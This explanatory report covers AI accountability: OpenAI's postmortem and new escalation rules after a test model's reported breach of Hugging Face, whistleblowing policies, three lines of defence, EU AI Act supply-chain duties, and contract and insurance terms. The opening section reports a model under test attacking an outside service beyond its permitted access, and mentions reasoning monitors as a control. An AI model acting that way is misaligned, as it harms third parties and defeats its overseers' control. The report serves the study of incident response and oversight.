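The public evidence doesn't explain that decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises OpenAI's report for including essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Staff may have lacked the authority to stop the test, misjudged the danger or followed a rule that was too lenient, and each would need a different remedy. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that their assignment covered only 7 to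 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and June.

Legal proceedings may reveal more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

OpenAI's judgement of the early signals varies slightly between two documents published the same day. It wrote in the technical report that some of them "could have" led to an earlier response, but used "should have" in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

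### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI already had an incident plan when this happened, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026. The framework describes procedures for judging an incident's severity and notifying the right teams, and lists employees' warnings among the ways to detect an incident. Its section on responsibility names two of OpenAI's legal entities and the board of one of them, and refers readers to another document for more detail. A regulator can use that section to find out which company to contact, but it doesn't help an engineer on call on a Saturday, such as 27 June, decide whether to stop a test.

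The new rules address that decision more directly. OpenAI is drawing up a list of model behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. The rules will also specify which teams must take part and who can pause a test, isolate systems or approve a restart. They cover employees' observations as well as automated alarms, which matters because the warning in May came from people.

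For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff seem to have needed a reason to pause activity. Whether the new policy would have prevented the breach depends on how severe the June alert would have been rated, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That system was not monitoring these tests. OpenAI tested it retrospectively, after improving it using lessons from the incident, so the result probably overstates somewhat how well it would have worked. An earlier alarm would have prevented the break-in only if someone had then stopped the test.

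OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a limit set in advance makes it easier to stop. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company reported that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the breach, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's internal policy had committed it to pausing development at that level, and it paused some training for two weeks, its first pause for safety reasons. The breach may also have made the decision easier. OpenAI said the breach had shown how urgent its new safeguards were, though they were not a direct reaction to it.

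### Reporting past your own manager

A concern can still go no further if the manager who receives it wants to launch the system. Employees then need a way to raise it with someone else, and protection from punishment for doing so.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees, interns and contractors report safety concerns to the compliance team, anonymously if they wish. That team can pass a concern to senior leaders, an internal group of safety leaders or a committee of the board. The company prohibits retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone who has spoken up. Employees may also go to a public authority without telling OpenAI first. The California attorney general's hotline, for example, takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems and breaches of the state's frontier AI law.

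Protection for going to the press is narrower. According to the policy's appendix on EU law, it may apply if the employee has already reported the concern and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit. It may also apply if the employee reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent danger, or that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

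The policy gives stronger guarantees to reports of misconduct than to warnings about risk. If someone reports that a colleague deliberately broke a safety rule, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two working days, investigates it and normally gives an update within 30 days. If someone reports a dangerous model and nobody has broken a rule, the policy sets no deadline and does not guarantee a formal investigation. The compliance team consults experts and may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter.

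A reasonable argument for the difference is that an investigator can establish whether someone broke a rule, but well-informed people can disagree about whether a model is safe enough. OpenAI also prefers people to raise such concerns in ordinary project discussions, where colleagues understand the details. Still, a warning about risk may be more urgent than a report of a broken rule, and the company could promise to reply within a few days without promising to agree.

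The benefits firm has no compliance department. It could ask a non-executive director (a board member who doesn't help run the company) to receive concerns, and give every employee that director's phone number.

### Whether staff speak up and what follows

A reporting line is useful only if people use it and someone responds. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed 123 software practitioners who had seen ethical issues in their software. Of these, 61% felt that others valued their opinions on such issues, but a quarter felt they could rarely or never intervene, and 19% rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues. Women were significantly more likely than men to share their views with those colleagues.

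Other staff never see a concern to raise. Widder and Nafus found in their 2022 interviews that people who worked on AI tended to regard preventing harm as somebody else's job, and more recent research suggests that good procedures don't necessarily change this. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) examined an organisation whose responsible AI (RAI) team had produced templates, step-by-step instructions and training. Most staff outside that team still treated responsible AI work as extra paperwork. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none.

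*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes how practitioners who repeatedly raise fairness concerns can become emotionally and morally fatigued in organisations focused on speed and performance targets. People from marginalised groups often reported more strain, partly because colleagues expected them to be the ones who noticed fairness problems. The researchers recommend building ethical work into explicit processes so that it doesn't depend on the resolve of a few individuals.

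This recommendation might work even though staff ignored a well-designed process, because a hand-over may be harder to ignore than a template. An employee can write "no concerns" on a template and carry on, and nobody has to reply. A hand-over requires a named person to answer by a certain date. This explanation is plausible but untested.

None of this research shows what makes a concern lead to a change. The survey measured whether people felt heard, not whether anyone changed the product, and the other two findings are about attitudes and strain. A company could produce better evidence from its own register by recording who raised each concern, how long the reply took and what changed. If developers' concerns about appeals led to changes and phone staff's concerns didn't, the company might see that pattern in a year of entries.

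### The three lines of defence

Large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The first is the operating teams, which provide the product and manage its risks. The second is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who help and challenge those teams. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board rather than to the managers it audits.

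In the log example, the infrastructure team and the developers are the first line. A compliance officer would ask how the firm could warn claimants about a month-old error if it keeps logs for only a week. An auditor would later check whether anyone had answered that question and tell the board if nobody had.

Schuett argues that this arrangement could expose gaps in AI companies, such as a risk that two teams each believe the other is handling. It could also give directors information that hasn't passed through executives. Non-executive directors work part-time and otherwise depend on what executives tell them.

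The staff best able to recognise AI risks often have no clear place in the three lines. Schuett observed in 2022 that safety, ethics and policy teams rarely thought of themselves as responsible for risk management. Existing risk departments at large technology companies mostly worried about lawsuits and reputation. A safety researcher could therefore spot a danger that no risk manager had been asked to look for. Schuett recommends widening the duties of existing risk and audit teams rather than creating new ones for AI, because new teams could blur responsibility further.

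The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, 75% of internal audit professionals who knew the model said their organisation followed it. As of late 2022, big technology companies had internal auditors but did not appear to use the model.

Critics of the model point to banks, where operating teams had reasons to put profit before caution. Compliance staff can be too close to those teams, or know too little about their work to challenge it. They may also not realise that they see only what the operating teams choose to show them. Auditors sometimes arrive too late or side with management.

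Schuett accepts many of these points but thinks they are reasons to set the model up carefully, not to abandon it. There is little evidence to settle the argument, and Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines reduce risk. The closest evidence is a survey about internal audit alone. It covered 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. However, an audit can lower perceived risk by reassuring managers, even if it makes nothing safer.

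A small firm can't afford three departments, but it can keep the most useful part of the idea by having someone other than a risk's owner check the owner's work. Once a year, an outside reviewer could pick a dozen entries from the register and ask to see the measure each one describes.

### When everyone signs

Adding more checks can also weaken responsibility. Schuett quotes critics of the model who say "when there are several people in charge", nobody really is. Each person who signs a release form may assume the others have read it properly.

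Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of serious faults. The firm then requires four signatures, and each reviewer relaxes and catches only 30%. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, the four together catch about 76%, slightly fewer than the single reviewer did. Releases also take longer, and it is harder to find out afterwards who should have noticed a missed fault.

The best reply is to separate advice from the decision. Compliance staff, security engineers and claimants' representatives can all comment on a release, but one named person decides and records why. Schuett similarly wants a single executive to be accountable for the risk management process, with other teams supporting it. For catastrophic risks, however, Schuett prefers some duplicated work to a gap, which seems right where a missed fault could cause irreversible harm.

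A company can give several people the power to stop a release without weakening that power. If any of four people can stop it, one attentive person is enough, whereas a release that needs four signatures depends on all four signers paying attention. Giving more people this power leads to more unnecessary stops, so the company has to be able to check a concern and restart quickly.

The Hugging Face incident supports both sides of this argument. Several groups at OpenAI had some responsibility for the tests, and none of them stopped the tests before the breach. OpenAI's remedy brings more teams into the response, which could make the confusion worse, but the company also promises to settle who may pause a test and who may restart it. Settling that probably matters more than adding teams.

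The benefits firm could let any developer pause the assistant but allow only the managing director to approve a restart, with a written reason. If the managing director also promised the council the launch date, the non-executive director should see that reason before the assistant goes back online.

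## Passing duties and information along the supply chain

The firm's managing director can settle a dispute between the firm's departments but can't give orders to the model company or the council. When a risk crosses from one organisation to another, whoever knows about it has to tell someone who can act, and often they don't.

According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, suppliers may keep a known risk confidential, may not realise they have created one, or may be unable to find one by testing their own products because the risk arises only when a customer combines them.

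*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses two AI systems. One scores patients' risk before an operation, and the other uses that score to decide how readily to raise the alarm afterwards. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the same score now means something slightly different, so the alarm system may miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed that system.

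A contract can require suppliers to share what they know. But the Queen Mary University of London researchers who gave the three reasons say this assumes that buyers can specify what they need and that suppliers understand the request. The benefits firm, for example, can't ask about a weakness it has never heard of.

### What has to travel in each direction

The council and the firm need to know how the model behaves, and the firm and the model company need to know what happens when people use it.

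| Direction | Information | In the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the council | Limits of use | The model company advises against using the model for legal deadlines without a checked source |
| Towards the council | Test results | Error rates for each language and benefit, with the number of questions tested |
| Towards the council | Known failures | The model tends to leave out exceptions when it summarises long rules |
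| Towards the council | Notice of changes | The date of an update, what it alters and how long the old version stays available |
| Towards the model company | Incidents | Twelve claimants received the same wrong appeal date |
| Towards the model company | Real uses | Phone staff read the assistant's answers aloud to callers |
| Towards the model company | Complaints | Claimants find the Somali answers hard to follow |

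When the council tells the firm how people use the assistant, it can easily leave out some real uses because nothing has gone wrong yet. The firm may have tested the assistant assuming that claimants would read its answers on a screen, next to a link to the official rule, but callers never see that link. If the council tells the firm that some claimants phone, the firm can add a spoken version that includes the source.

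Complaints about benefits contain private details, so the council should remove names and circumstances before passing them on. The model company rarely needs more than the type of question, the wrong answer and how often it occurred.

### When the model company issues an update

Suppose the firm's filter checks dates in an answer against the official table, but recognises them only when they are written like "4 March". After an update, the model writes "04/03" instead, so the filter lets the answer through unchecked. If one appeal answer in 200 contains a wrong date that the filter would previously have caught, then with 10,000 appeal questions a year, about 50 claimants would get a wrong date.

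The firm's daily test would probably miss this. Only about ten of its 200 random questions concern appeals, so it would find a wrong date roughly once every 20 days. A single extra error would rarely trigger an alarm that requires seven errors.

If the model company announces the update two weeks ahead and lets customers test it, the firm can run 3,000 appeal questions through the whole assistant. It would expect to find about 15 wrong dates and could repair the filter before any claimant used the new version. A line in the announcement about date formats would help the firm find the fault faster. But the model company has little reason to mention such a small change unless customers have told it that their software depends on the format.

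If the update goes live without notice, the council may be the first to notice the effects, when people who appeal late explain where they got their date. The council should tell the firm the same day. The firm can then return to the old version, if the model company still offers it, and report the fault so the model company can warn customers with similar filters.

### How complete developers' documentation is

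A firm choosing a model usually starts with the developer's public documents, which often leave out what the firm most needs to know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025), which scores major AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be because the 2025 edition updated the criteria and covered some companies for the first time. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing they used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

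The 13 companies' scores vary widely around the average, falling into three groups at around 75, 35 and 15 (Stanford University, 2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses received about five times as many points as the others in the "upstream" category, which covers what goes into building a model. Business customers may insist on information that consumers don't ask for, but four companies are too few to show this.

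Less prominent developers usually describe their models in a model card, a short document about a model's purpose, tests and limits. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered technical matters such as architecture, but only about 65% mentioned safety tests and 60% uses to avoid, often superficially. Information about usage appeared under 97 headings, so a buyer comparing several models may struggle to find it.

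The same researchers had three language models score the public documentation of 50 AI models. The 50 models together lost 124 of a possible 200 points for their documentation of hallucinations, the invented answers that matter most to the benefits firm. The scores measure whether developers published detailed information, not whether it was true, and paying customers may get more in private. The researchers also found that developers rarely update documentation when a model changes. Draft EU guidelines from 2025 called for an update with each new version, according to a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*.

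Information can also change as companies pass it on. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences, which set out what others may do with data or software, from datasets through models to applications. In 91,067 of 232,270 chains (39%), an unknown licence at one stage became a definite one at a later stage. Some licences that imposed obligations became permissive. The study didn't cover safety information, but a warning against using a model for legal deadlines could also disappear if each company writes its own description. The study advises rights holders to back up a licence with a contract or controlled access, and the model company could do the same for its most important limits.

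### Duties under the EU AI Act

Suppose the firm sells an Irish council the version of the assistant that assesses whether each claimant qualifies. This version is probably high-risk, so the full set of duties would apply from December 2027.

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (the model company) | Document training and testing, and inform companies that build on the model. For models with systemic risk, also evaluate and reduce that risk and report serious incidents |
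| Provider of a high-risk system (the firm) | Manage risks, test the system, document it and give deployers instructions |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (the council) | Follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs |

The model company's duty is to provide general information about its model. The Queen Mary researchers give the example of a developer that must document known bias in its training data but doesn't have to predict how the risks of a bank using the model would differ between Frankfurt and London. The benefits firm can therefore expect a general description of the model and has to find out for itself how the model handles Irish benefit rules.

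The council has to send information back to the provider. According to the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a deployer must tell the provider and the authorities, and stop using the system, if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first and then the authorities. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Deleting logs after seven days, as the firm does, would be far too soon.

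Before first using the assistant, the council must also assess its effect on fundamental rights, including who is likely to be affected, what could harm them and how they can complain. It must consider the firm's information, so the assessment will be incomplete if the manual is.

The council can't rely on ignorance as a defence. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and blamed a poorly understood model. The Queen Mary researchers recount that the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that uses a system's output is responsible for that use. The case fell under data protection law, but it gives any council a strong reason to question its suppliers before signing a contract.

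### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market takes on a provider's duties even if it did not build the system, though a contract can allocate the duties differently. If the Irish council renamed the assistant "Ask the Council", it could become the provider unless the contract kept those duties with the firm.

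A company also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, if the council had bought the version that only explains general rules and then used its answers to decide claims, it would have become the provider of a high-risk system that it had no part in designing.

Some cases are much less clear. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which the personnel department starts using to summarise CVs. Employees still rank the candidates themselves, but the summaries may influence their rankings. A low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers.

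The other route is a substantial modification of a system that was already high-risk. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to choose staff for promotion and adds video analysis. These changes would probably count as a substantial modification. It is harder to classify an update in which the software's vendor only replaces the underlying model with a newer version, even if accuracy changes significantly. The classification depends partly on whether the vendor planned for such a change in its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The benefits firm could therefore plan for model updates in its assessment and specify the tests that each new version must pass.

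When a customer becomes the provider, the original provider must still help. Under the July 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council, this help includes sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

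That exception could encourage suppliers to add a standard sentence to their terms and refuse all help. However, that sentence alone may not keep a supplier's own product out of the high-risk category. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that, under the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a disclaimer will not be enough for a general-purpose system if the provider's other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A supplier that bans benefit decisions in its terms but shows them in its brochure would have a weak case that its product is not high-risk.

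### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service or other component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components don't need one, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

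The article doesn't specify what information is necessary. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, sees an advantage in this, because companies can adapt agreements to their products. But suppliers that don't know how much they will have to reveal may stop selling to high-risk customers, including those in medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, may publish voluntary model terms, which could reduce this uncertainty.

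*Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, proposes that suppliers publish some information, give some to customers in confidence, and show the most sensitive material only to regulators. For example, the model company could publish its error rates by language, tell the firm privately which prompts make the model ignore its instructions, and give the details of its weapons tests only to the regulator.

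CERRE proposes that companies pass information only to those they already have a contract with, since a provider may be unable to identify every supplier further up the chain. This is practical, but information could get lost at each step, as happened with the licences. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the project, and suppliers like them would benefit from a narrow duty. CERRE states that its members bear no responsibility for the papers' contents.

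For the benefits assistant, a useful agreement would give the firm 30 days' notice of each update, access to the new version during that time, and continued access to the old version for three months after the update. It would also name a person at each company to receive fault reports and set a deadline for replying.

### Fine-tuned models, open weights and agents

These rules work best when each company has one supplier and knows its customers.

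Suppose the firm uses a cloud company's service to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on past benefit letters. The firm has a contract with the cloud company but may have none with the model's original developer, whose test results no longer reliably describe the tuned model. In the 2025 draft guidelines, the AI Office proposed that the amount of computing used for the modification should determine whether a customer also becomes the model's provider. A small firm training on a few thousand letters would probably stay below any computing threshold, but it would still be responsible for the assistant and would have to repeat its tests.

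With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the firm decides when to update. No supplier can change the assistant overnight, but the developer may not know that the firm exists and so may be unable to warn it about a fault. The firm can reduce this problem by signing up for the developer's security notices and checking regularly for reported faults. On a plain reading of Article 25, the developer of a free general-purpose model still needs a written agreement with every provider that builds it into a high-risk system, but negotiating individually with thousands of anonymous users is impractical. Standard terms attached to the download might be enough, but the Act leaves this open.

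The rules fit worst when an agent chooses its own tools. Suppose the assistant searches the web while answering and takes a housing payment rate from a charity's outdated page. The firm could not have made an agreement with the charity beforehand, because the connection didn't exist until the assistant made it. Schnurr notes that the operator of such a website may not know the site has become part of a high-risk system. Many of these services are free to use but not open-source, so the exemption doesn't clearly cover them.

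An agent may also start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should. If a council gives a general agent access to its email and asks it to clear a backlog, the agent might begin sorting claims by how likely they are to succeed. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to this, because its rule about changing a system's purpose assumes that someone has chosen the new purpose.

The Queen Mary researchers argue that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards can't be enough, and that the organisation using it must set technical limits on what it can do. The firm could restrict the assistant to ten approved sources, make agreements with their owners where possible, and log which source supplied each figure. This would make the assistant less flexible, but the firm would know whom to contact when a figure was wrong.

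### How much the model developer should carry

BSA, a trade association for software companies, wants laws to match each company's duties to its role. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* distinguishes developers, integrators (which build a model into a product) and deployers. Developers know how they built a model but generally not how others use it. Integrators know what they changed. Deployers know how the system is actually used and often deal directly with consumers. BSA argues that matching duties to this knowledge avoids obligations that companies can't meet, protects customers better and makes the law workable.

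Others want the companies at the start of the chain to do more. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some risks are best handled in the model itself. For example, a developer can stop a model from reproducing private training data more reliably than hundreds of customers can with separate filters. They add that American software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto users who lacked the control to do it. The Queen Mary researchers also want regulation to take account of suppliers. Microsoft funded their research and, as a major supplier, doesn't obviously benefit from this conclusion.

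*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) would give safety and transparency duties to companies that train models, and risk management and oversight duties to those that adapt or use them. BSA could accept much of this, depending on how demanding the safety duties were.

BSA's case is strongest for harms that depend on local circumstances. The model company can't know that a council has closed its advice desk, and it might refuse all public-sector customers if a law made it responsible for every such detail.

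BSA's case is weaker where it relies on privacy law, which separates companies that decide how to use personal data from those that process it on their instructions. A model company doesn't work on its customers' instructions in the same way, because it decides how the model behaves and when to change it. BSA's paper also describes what each company knows but doesn't propose a duty to share it. A law based only on roles could leave a customer responsible for testing an update it was never told about.

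It makes sense to keep BSA's roles, add a duty to share information, and require developers to deal with faults that appear regardless of who uses the model. The model company would then be responsible for a general tendency to invent dates, the firm for an outdated table, and the council for an unanswered phone. The firm would still have to test each update, because the model company may not realise that a new date format matters to anyone.

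## Sharing losses through contracts and insurance

The firm needs early access from the model company to test an update before it reaches claimants, and it usually secures that access by contract. Clauses about conduct, such as one requiring early access, can prevent harm to claimants, while payment clauses mostly determine which company loses money afterwards.

### Clauses about conduct

The wording in this table is invented and much shorter than a lawyer would make it.

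| Clause | Example | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "The council may use the assistant to explain benefit rules, but not to decide claims." | Staff relying on answers the firm never tested for that purpose |
| Human review | "An adviser must approve every answer about an appeal before the claimant receives it." | Wrong deadlines reaching claimants |
| Notice of changes | "The model company will give 30 days' notice of each update and let the firm test it." | A faulty update going live |
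| Notice of incidents | "Each party will report a repeated wrong answer to the other within one working day." | More claimants getting the same answer |
| Audit | "The council may inspect the firm's test results and risk register twice a year." | The firm skipping measures it promised |
| Suspension | "The council may switch the assistant off at any time and pays no fees while it is off." | Staff leaving a faulty system running to avoid a dispute |

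Contract clauses help only if someone uses them. For example, a right to inspect the risk register does nothing for claimants if nobody at the council asks to see it.

Suppliers' standard terms often contain weaker versions of these clauses. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI notifies customers of an update only if the update "materially reduces" what the service can do. A new date format that gets past the firm's filter would probably not require notice. Customers can also get a copy of an independent audit once a year on request, but the audit covers security, not whether answers are correct.

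Suspension rights can also harm claimants. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend a customer's access for several reasons, including an attack on its services or a material increase in the cost of providing them. Anthropic owes nothing for the resulting losses. During a suspension, claimants would have to rely on the council's phone staff.

The same terms leave customers to decide where a person should review the model's output, but require them to tell users to check factual statements before relying on them. The firm would therefore have a contractual duty to warn users, which is the weakest safeguard. The terms would not require a stronger one, though the firm's contract with the council could.

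Suppliers seem more willing to accept clauses about conduct than clauses about payment. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a contract software company, lists disclosure, audit rights and incident notices among the clauses becoming standard, and accuracy warranties and liability for invented answers among those still in dispute. A small buyer may therefore get more by asking for test access than for a larger payout.

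Public bodies buying AI can use model clauses instead of drafting every contract term themselves. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. A council can put such clauses in its tender, so that every bidder has to include the cost of meeting them in its price.

### Clauses about payment

A warranty is a promise that something is true or will stay true. For example, the firm might promise that every appeal deadline the assistant gives will match the official table. If a deadline doesn't match, the council can claim compensation for breach of contract without proving that the firm was careless.

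An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's specified losses, for example, "The firm will pay the council's costs arising from wrong answers." It often covers legal fees as well as compensation.

A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. A typical clause would be "Neither party will owe the other more than the fees paid in the previous 12 months." Contracts often also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, so a customer may recover less than the cap.

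These clauses can change how a firm behaves if the sums are large enough. A firm that would have to pay for every wrong deadline has a good reason to check its table. The incentive is weaker when the cap on liability is low or the firm has too little money to pay.

### What two model suppliers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer business customers an indemnity for claims about intellectual property, such as copyright. Neither offers one for wrong answers.

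| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity for the customer | Intellectual property claims about paid use of the service or its output | Intellectual property claims about the service or its output |
| Main exclusions | Modified output, output combined with other companies' technology, the customer's own data, trademark claims | Modified or combined output, safety features the customer ignored, trademark claims, trial versions |
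| Promise about quality | None; it expressly disclaims accuracy | The service will broadly match its documentation |
| Cap on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event |
| Outside the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
| Indirect losses | Excluded | Excluded, with some exceptions |

The exclusions for output come from OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), and most of the other OpenAI entries come from the May 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, records a newer agreement that took effect in January 2026. The site's August copy still excluded indirect losses. Large customers may also negotiate better terms.

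Even the copyright indemnity might not help the benefits firm much. Its assistant combines the model with a rule library and other software, and both suppliers exclude claims that arise from such combinations.

The May 2025 agreement also requires customers to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim related to their application. The liability cap doesn't apply to this indemnity. If claimants sued OpenAI over the benefits assistant, the small firm could therefore have to pay OpenAI's legal bill.

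OpenAI's current terms make customers responsible for supervising its agents and for what the agents do on their behalf, including any payments they make. If the council later let an OpenAI agent approve emergency payments, the council would need to set its own spending limits, because it would be unlikely to recover losses from OpenAI.

### Counts from many contracts

These terms are fairly typical. Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) draws on 16,140 signed agreements from companies that use its free standard contracts. Of the agreements for online software, 96% capped liability at an amount equal to the fees. About 7% had a higher cap for particular claims, such as privacy breaches, and 10% left some claims unlimited, usually extreme ones such as fraud.

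All these companies started from the same template, which probably makes their contracts more alike than contracts in general, so the changes over time are more informative. The share of agreements with negotiated edits about AI rose from under 4% in 2024 to 20% in the year to June 2026. Some of the new wording makes customers solely responsible for the accuracy of the AI's output.

Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compares a sample of AI suppliers' contracts with ordinary software contracts, using data from the contract rating company TermScout. Caps on the supplier's liability were about equally common, appearing in 88% of the AI contracts and 81% of the software contracts. But only 17% of the AI contracts included a promise that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of the software contracts, and 17% included a promise to comply with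 all applicable laws, compared with 36%. Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts, so small differences may mean little.

Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) found that AI-specific terms were rare in a set of more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Common Paper's figures, because companies publish only some of their contracts and many of those in the set date from before AI clauses became common.

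### How the firm comes to owe £510,000

Suppose a model update makes the assistant give wrong answers for several weeks. The council spends £400,000 reviewing 4,000 claims and £200,000 compensating 500 claimants, at £400 each. The firm has promised to cover all £600,000.

The firm paid the model company £90,000 over the past year, and the model company's terms cap its liability at that amount. The firm therefore bears at least £510,000 of the loss from an update it neither made nor asked for.

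The firm may not recover even the £90,000. It would have to show that the model company broke a promise or was otherwise legally at fault, which is difficult when the terms disclaim accuracy. The model company could also argue that compensation the firm pays to its own customers is an indirect loss.

*AI and accountability* (2025), by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes a "squeezed middle" of companies that build on someone else's AI model. Their customers may demand strong protection while the model's supplier refuses to give them equivalent terms.

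Different contracts would divide the same £600,000 differently. The last row assumes that the council pays the firm £150,000 a year.

| Terms | Model company pays | Firm pays | Council pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm covers everything, model company's cap is £90,000 | £90,000 | £510,000 | £0 |
| Firm covers everything but can't recover from the model company | £0 | £600,000 | £0 |
| Firm covers everything, model company's cap is £180,000 | £180,000 | £420,000 | £0 |
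| Firm's own cap is one year's fees, model company's cap is £90,000 | £90,000 | £60,000 | £450,000 |

The council might prefer the first row, but the firm can keep its promise only if it has the money. If the firm has £200,000 and no insurance, the council will get at most £290,000, including the money from the model company. It may also lose its supplier, because the firm will probably go out of business.

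Model companies have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. If the same update caused £600,000 of losses for each of 200 customers, the total would be £120 million, while those customers pay £18 million a year at £90,000 each. Without a cap, the model company would have to charge much more or refuse customers whose uses it can't assess.

However, a cap also gives the model company less reason to be careful. Suppose a £5,000 test would catch the fault, which has a 2% chance of occurring. The council's expected loss is £12,000, so the test is worth running. But if the model company can owe no more than £90,000, its expected cost is only £1,800, and it would save money by skipping the test. If three such customers could claim, the company's expected cost would rise to £5,400, more than the price of the test. The problem is therefore worst for faults that affect only one or two customers.

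### What a company in the middle can negotiate

The firm could ask the model company for a higher liability cap, known as a supercap, for specified failures such as an update released without notice. In Common Paper's latest figures, 2.7% of agreements had a supercap of twice the fees and 1.7% had one of five times the fees. A cap of five times the fees would let the firm recover up to £450,000, leaving it to bear at least £150,000 of the loss.

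A small customer is unlikely to get that from a large supplier. The right to keep using the old version while testing the new one may be easier to get, since the supplier can offer it to everyone without taking on more liability. It's also more useful, because the firm could find the fault before any claimant received a wrong answer.

The firm should then try to base its promise to the council on what it can control. For example, it could accept full liability for an outdated rule library and for releasing an update without running an agreed 3,000-question test. If an update passed that test but still failed, the firm could limit its liability to one year's fees.

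The council should refuse a clause that excludes the firm's liability for every fault in the model. Such a clause would give the firm little financial reason to test updates, although nobody else in the supply chain is better placed to test them on benefit questions.

The council could also require the firm to carry insurance and show proof of it each year. Only 13% of the software agreements in Common Paper's report required any insurance, and about 7% required cover for professional errors, the type most relevant to wrong advice.

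### Exclusions in ordinary insurance

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI. Their general wording might still cover a loss involving AI, and insurers call this silent cover. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, lists several kinds of policy that may cover such losses, including cyber insurance, general liability insurance and insurance against errors in technology services. Silent cover is unreliable, though, because the insurer and the customer may not discover that they disagree about what is covered until the customer makes a claim.

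Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the US, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. (It shares the initials ISO with the international standards body but is unrelated to it.) Its parent company, Verisk, described them to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*:

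| Form | Losses it excludes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation. Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-based model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big "I", a US association of insurance agents. That definition would include the benefits assistant.

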